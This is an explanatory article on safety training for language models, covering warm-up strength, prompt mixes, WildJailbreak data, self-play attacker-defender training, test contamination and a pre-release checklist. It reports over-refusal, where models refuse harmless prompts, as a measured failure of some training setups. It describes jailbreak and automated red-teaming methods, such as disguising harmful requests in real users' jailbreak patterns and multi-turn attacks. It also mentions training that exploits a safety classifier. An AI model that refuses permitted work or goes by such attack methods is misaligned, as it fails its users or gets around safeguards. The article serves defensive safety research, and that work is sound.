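Safety demonstrations aren't always necessary. Mu and colleagues started with a model that already gave many safe responses, and the rule-based reward made it about as safe without demonstrations as with them. But demonstrations improved the style of its refusals. The model gave an ideal refusal to 77% of the prompts that called for one when it was trained with demonstrations, and to 62% without them.

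### How strong the warm-up should be

For the TARS warm-up, Kim and colleagues took 1,000 harmful prompts from three public datasets: 400 from WildJailbreak, 300 from Aegis and 300 from SafeEdit. DeepSeek-R1 wrote four responses to each prompt. The team removed responses with empty reasoning, which left about 3,600 examples. The examples didn't have to be perfectly safe, because they were mainly meant to show the model how to reason about a request.

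The team compared three strengths of warm-up. They varied the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, and trained the strongest version for more epochs. They then sampled eight responses to each harmless training prompt and scored them with the reward model.

| | Learning rate $1\times10^{-5}$ | $3\times10^{-5}$, 3 epochs | $1\times10^{-4}$, 6 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
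| Average score of the eight | 0.893 | 0.912 | 0.849 |
| Best score of the eight | 0.947 | 0.950 | 0.912 |

After reinforcement learning, the middle warm-up setting gave the best balance between safety and refusals, and the widest range of trade-offs when the team varied the share of harmful prompts. The heavy warm-up gave a narrower range and more refusals, and the weakest did slightly worse than the heavy one.

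Kim and colleagues think the heavy warm-up made the model's reasoning too confident, so it explored less during reinforcement learning. They treat the best score among eight responses as a measure of diversity. But the heavy version's average score fell even further than its best score, so it had the widest gap between the two (0.064, against 0.038 for the middle setting). The scores therefore show that heavy training made responses to harmless prompts worse, but not that it made them less varied. Every warm-up prompt was harmful, so the model may have learned too much from one kind of request.

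Stopping early makes sense in either case. The heavy version's loss on held-out examples rose during training, a standard sign of overfitting that a developer can watch for. Kim and Kumar later started SEAR from the light TARS checkpoint because of its exploratory behaviour.

A warm-up containing only refusals can quickly teach a model to refuse harmless prompts. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) tried this on five models. Three of them refused more than 80% of harmless prompts by the tenth update, and the other two did so by the thirtieth. A developer who tests only at the end of each epoch could miss the period when the model was still usable.

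Adding helpful examples made the models more selective, but the right proportion differed between models. When refusals were cut from 30% to 5% of the data, the model ALLaM's refusal rate fell from 28% to 18% on harmless prompts and only from 95% to 92% on harmful ones. With the same 5%, another model, Fanar, refused 9% of harmless prompts but only 79% of harmful ones. With the mixtures the team selected, the models refused 90–93% of harmful prompts and 14–23% of harmless ones. Those rates would still give reinforcement learning both answers and refusals to compare on many prompts.

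### A mix of 2,000 prompts

Kim and colleagues used 2,000 prompts in each reinforcement learning run, and in their middle setting half were harmful. The table shows that mix, assuming the team drew the harmful prompts in proportion to the size of each source.

| Source | Kind of prompt | Number |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | Harmful requests written by a model | 400 |
| Aegis | Harmful requests from a safety dataset | 200 |
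| Automated red-teaming | Attacks on the warmed-up model | 400 |
| UltraFeedback | Ordinary instructions | 500 |
| OR-Bench, easier part | Boundary prompts | 500 |

The harmful prompts from WildJailbreak and Aegis differed from those in the warm-up. Adding the OR-Bench prompts reduced refusals on XSTest whether harmful prompts made up 50%, 70% or 90% of the mix.

Harmful and harmless prompts can contribute unequally to training even when the mix contains the same number of each. Suppose that the warmed-up model gives a fully safe response to harmful prompts 95% of the time. With groups of eight responses, only about 34% of the harmful prompts would at first produce a group with unequal scores and so affect training. Responses to harmless prompts get a continuous score from a preference model, so almost all of their groups would have unequal scores. Developers should count the groups with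 unequal scores for each kind of prompt before deciding that a mix needs more harmful prompts.

Mu and colleagues tested the proportions of prompt types in three ways. According to human labels, their main mix had 2,679 prompts to answer, 2,679 to refuse with a hard refusal and 513 to refuse with a soft refusal. Under the automatic labels used for the rule-based reward, the mix had 2,855 prompts to answer and 2,537 hard refusals.

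- **Hard refusals compared with prompts to answer:** a higher ratio made the model safer but increased over-refusal.
- **Share of the safety prompts used in training:** using more of them generally made the model safer and slightly more likely to over-refuse. Refusal style improved most.
- **Soft refusals:** raising their number from about a quarter of the number of comply prompts to about the same number improved their style without making the other safety measures worse.

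The third result suggests checking each response type separately. Self-harm prompts made up less than a tenth of the main mix, so the model could do badly on them without lowering its overall score much.

### How failed tests become training data

When an attack gets a harmful answer from the model, the prompt reveals a weakness that more training might fix. The developer can use the prompt in reinforcement learning by labeling it and adding it to the training mix, but someone also has to write a safe response before it can be used in a supervised pass.

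Kim and colleagues automated the search for such prompts. A second model wrote prompts to test the warmed-up model, and the team stored them in a grid of ten kinds of risk and twelve styles. The grid helped keep one successful style from filling the whole set. The team favoured prompts that the model was more vulnerable to. Of the 2,000 harmful prompts in their pool, 800 came from this search.

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes WildJailbreak, a public set of about 262,000 prompts with responses. GPT-4 wrote plain harmful requests and harmless ones that resembled them. Models then disguised both kinds using patterns from real users' jailbreak attempts. Filters removed the disguised harmful prompts that had drifted off topic or posed little risk. Each remaining disguised harmful prompt was paired with the refusal written for its plain version.

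The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 300,000 ordinary examples plus different parts of the set. In the table, "disguised" prompts look like jailbreaks, whether or not they ask for anything harmful.

| Safety data added | HarmBench, attack success | Disguised harmful prompts, attack success | Safe XSTest prompts refused | Disguised harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 8.4% | 0.8% |
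| Plain prompts only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| Disguised prompts only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| Harmful prompts only, plain and disguised | 5.7% | 0.2% | 10.0% | 54.4% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 8.8% | 1.6% |

Training on harmful prompts alone made the model refuse more than half of the harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. XSTest barely detected the problem because its prompts are short and plain. A developer who adds failed jailbreak tests to the training data therefore needs harmless prompts written in the same style for training and testing.

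A few hundred examples can teach a model to refuse plain harmful requests, but teaching it to resist disguised ones also took more data. Adding 2,000 WildJailbreak examples to 150,000 ordinary ones improved safety substantially, but the model needed up to 60,000 of them to handle more than 95% of harmful and harmless prompts correctly.

Data that suits one stage may not suit the other. The researchers also fine-tuned the model on existing public safety data, much of it the preferred responses from preference datasets. The attack success rate on HarmBench was 66%, higher than with no safety data. A preferred response only has to be better than the response it was compared with, so it can help train a reward model and still be a poor example to imitate.

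### Attackers that learn during training

A fixed set of attacks becomes less useful as the model learns to resist it. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, had one model generate new attacks while it learned to defend against them. Each round has four steps:

1. The model, acting as the attacker, receives a harmful or harmless prompt and rewrites it.
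2. The same model, acting as the defender, responds without seeing the attacker's reasoning.
3. A classifier checks whether the rewritten prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether it is a refusal.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the model for both roles.

The attacker wins points for obtaining a harmful answer and for getting the defender to refuse a harmless prompt. Otherwise, the defender could win by refusing everything. Half of the 26,000 starting prompts were harmless, and the attacker earns a further reward for preserving the original prompt's harmful or harmless intent, which keeps the mix balanced.

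Liu and colleagues also ran supervised training alongside reinforcement learning, using 30,000 examples of the original model's own responses. These are their results for Qwen2.5-14B:

| Training | Disguised harmful prompts, attack success | Disguised harmless prompts answered | Safe XSTest prompts answered | Preferred to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 99.2% | 95.6% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks, with supervised examples | 50.5% | 98.8% | 96.9% | 35.5% |
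| Self-play, with supervised examples | 37.2% | 96.9% | 96.3% | 38.1% |
| Self-play only | 27.2% | 95.5% | 97.1% | 21.0% |

Self-play produced a safer model than training on fixed attacks, though the model refused disguised harmless prompts slightly more often. Including supervised examples made the model somewhat less safe but prevented a large drop in the quality of ordinary conversation. The supervised stage can therefore remain useful after reinforcement learning has begun.

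The defender trained on fixed attacks seemed almost perfect during training but did worse on unfamiliar tests. Holding the defender fixed caused a similar problem for the attacker, which used a single tactic in 86% of its prompts.

Liu and colleagues prove that the defender would respond safely to every prompt if the game reached equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour. The proof defines "safe" by the reward model's score, so it doesn't cover the reward model's mistakes, and real training may never reach equilibrium. An attack spread over several turns still succeeded against the trained 14-billion-parameter model 66% of the time, down from 76%.

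Later work varies who plays the attacker. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) uses separate attacker and defender models, with rewards that aren't exact opposites. In *MAGIC* (2026), the attacker first gets its own supervised warm-up. The attacker and defender then take turns training on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, and the attacker is frozen while the defender learns.

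*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter defender against attackers of two sizes, and the larger attacker produced the more robust defender. The 2025 two-model method still did better on two of the four jailbreak tests, so the newer approach isn't a clear improvement.

### Keeping training prompts out of the tests

A test prompt that enters the training data no longer shows how the model handles unfamiliar requests. Kim and colleagues faced this problem when they compared TARS with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts a model's internal representations when it starts to produce harmful text. Its designers had trained their released models on XSTest, so those models' XSTest scores would have been inflated.

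The team therefore retrained both circuit-breaker models without XSTest. The retrained Llama 3 8B model answered slightly fewer of the safe prompts. The retrained Mistral 7B model answered far fewer, because it had learned to produce gibberish as a defence, a weakness that did not show in its original score. To compare TARS with the released circuit-breaker models, the team used 500 ordinary requests from WildChat instead of XSTest.

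Removing exact copies of XSTest questions from the training data isn't enough to make XSTest an independent test. GPT-4 wrote WildJailbreak's plain harmless prompts using XSTest's categories as inspiration, so a model trained on them has seen similar kinds of prompts even if it has never seen an XSTest question. Liu and colleagues' models were trained on these prompts, so their XSTest results are weaker evidence than results on an unrelated set would be.

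The same problem affects jailbreak tests. The model trained on all four kinds of WildJailbreak data gave harmful answers to 1.7% of WildJailbreak's own harmful test prompts, but 14% of prompts based on a separate collection of handwritten jailbreaks.

*ReSI* (2026) is a useful example of how to separate the data. Its training prompts come from WildJailbreak's training split, with 128 requests held back for validation. WildJailbreak's separate test split is used to measure performance on familiar kinds of prompt. Other tests, including HarmBench, XSTest and an adaptive attack called X-Teaming, measure how well safety carries over to less familiar ones.

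A practical rule is to divide the original requests into training, validation and final test groups before anyone rewrites them, and to keep all variants of a request in the same group. Developers can use the validation group as often as they like to choose checkpoints and proportions, but should save the final test group for the release decision. At least one jailbreak suite and one over-refusal set should come from sources that supplied no training data. If a test prompt that the model failed later becomes a training example, the developer should replace it and its variants in the test with new requests.

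### What published recipes do

Meta's Llama 2 (2023) is an early example of a model trained in both stages. Meta included safety demonstrations in the supervised stage, then used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety in reinforcement learning. Röttger and colleagues found that Llama 2 fully refused 14% of safe XSTest prompts even without Meta's system prompt. For Llama 3 (2024), Meta used DPO instead of PPO and included borderline prompts in the safety data. Liu and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B answered 92.4% of the safe XSTest prompts, though they graded responses differently from Röttger and colleagues.

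In its 2024 Tülu 3 recipe, the Allen Institute for AI included refusal examples in the supervised data, some of them from WildJailbreak. It then trained with DPO, followed by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The institute's *Olmo 3* (2025) reports how a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's results on WildJailbreak's test prompts changed from stage to stage.

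| | Supervised pass | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused | 17.6% | 17.5% | 25.6% | 71.7% |
| Harmless prompts answered | 99.2% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 92.3% |

After the first three stages, the model almost never refused harmless requests, but it also refused few disguised harmful ones. Its safety score on a broader test that included real user conversations was already 86% after the supervised pass, so its weakness was mainly with disguised requests. Version 3.1 refused far more of these, but its rate of refusing harmless requests rose from 0.3% to 7.7%. One comparison model refused 99.6% of the harmful prompts but answered only 5.7% of the harmless ones.

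NVIDIA's recent recipes also include refusal examples in the supervised pass. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the developers added instructions to unsafe prompts to obtain suitable refusals, such as giving helpline information to users at risk of self-harm. A classifier then removed unsafe responses. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses 4,000 safety examples from that project alongside 822,000 tool-use conversations, about one safety example for every 200.

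*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) adds prompts designed to provoke over-refusal. Classifiers help choose a response type for each prompt, such as a brief refusal with a reason, or an answer to the harmless part of a request. A model then writes short reasoning about safety and a response that follows from it. A final filter removes unsafe responses but not mistaken refusals, so keeping those out of the demonstrations depends on choosing the right response type in the earlier step.

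Developers can also correct over-refusal in the preference stage. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a project on multilingual safety, found that instruction tuning made models safer but increased over-refusal. For harmless prompts, its DPO data for Apertus-8B pairs a helpful answer with an unnecessary refusal and marks the helpful answer as better. The researchers use a natural refusal from the model when they have one and otherwise force the model to refuse.

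A badly chosen reward can undo this work. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) reports that a four-billion-parameter model's refusal rate rose from 6.5% to 95.2% when the reward came only from a safety classifier, but was 6.2% with a hybrid reward. The team also used two other models to grade safety, in case training had taught the model to exploit the classifier.

### The order of checks before release

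It makes sense to run the cheap tests first and save the final test group until the model is otherwise ready.

1. **Fix the version to test.** Use the final parameters, system prompt and filters, since a change to any of them can change the refusal rate.
2. **Look for overlap.** Search both training stages for copies and close variants of the test prompts.
3. **Test ordinary use.** Check general ability and refusals of everyday requests. A collapse into refusal will show up here, before anyone spends time on attacks.
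4. **Test boundary prompts.** Include harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, and compare the results with those from the supervised checkpoint to see which stage caused any increase in refusals.
5. **Test harmful prompts.** Start with plain requests, then run the jailbreak suites. Report results by category and use a grader that played no part in training.
6. **Read a sample of responses.** Include refusals, partial answers and any reasoning that users can see.
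7. **Let people and programs attack the model.** Give them time to adapt and allow conversations of several turns. If they find a serious weakness, add related prompts to the training data, retrain and return to the first step.
8. **Run the final test group.** Set the pass marks beforehand and take the size of each test into account. If the model fails and the developer uses the results to retrain it, the next version needs a new final test group.
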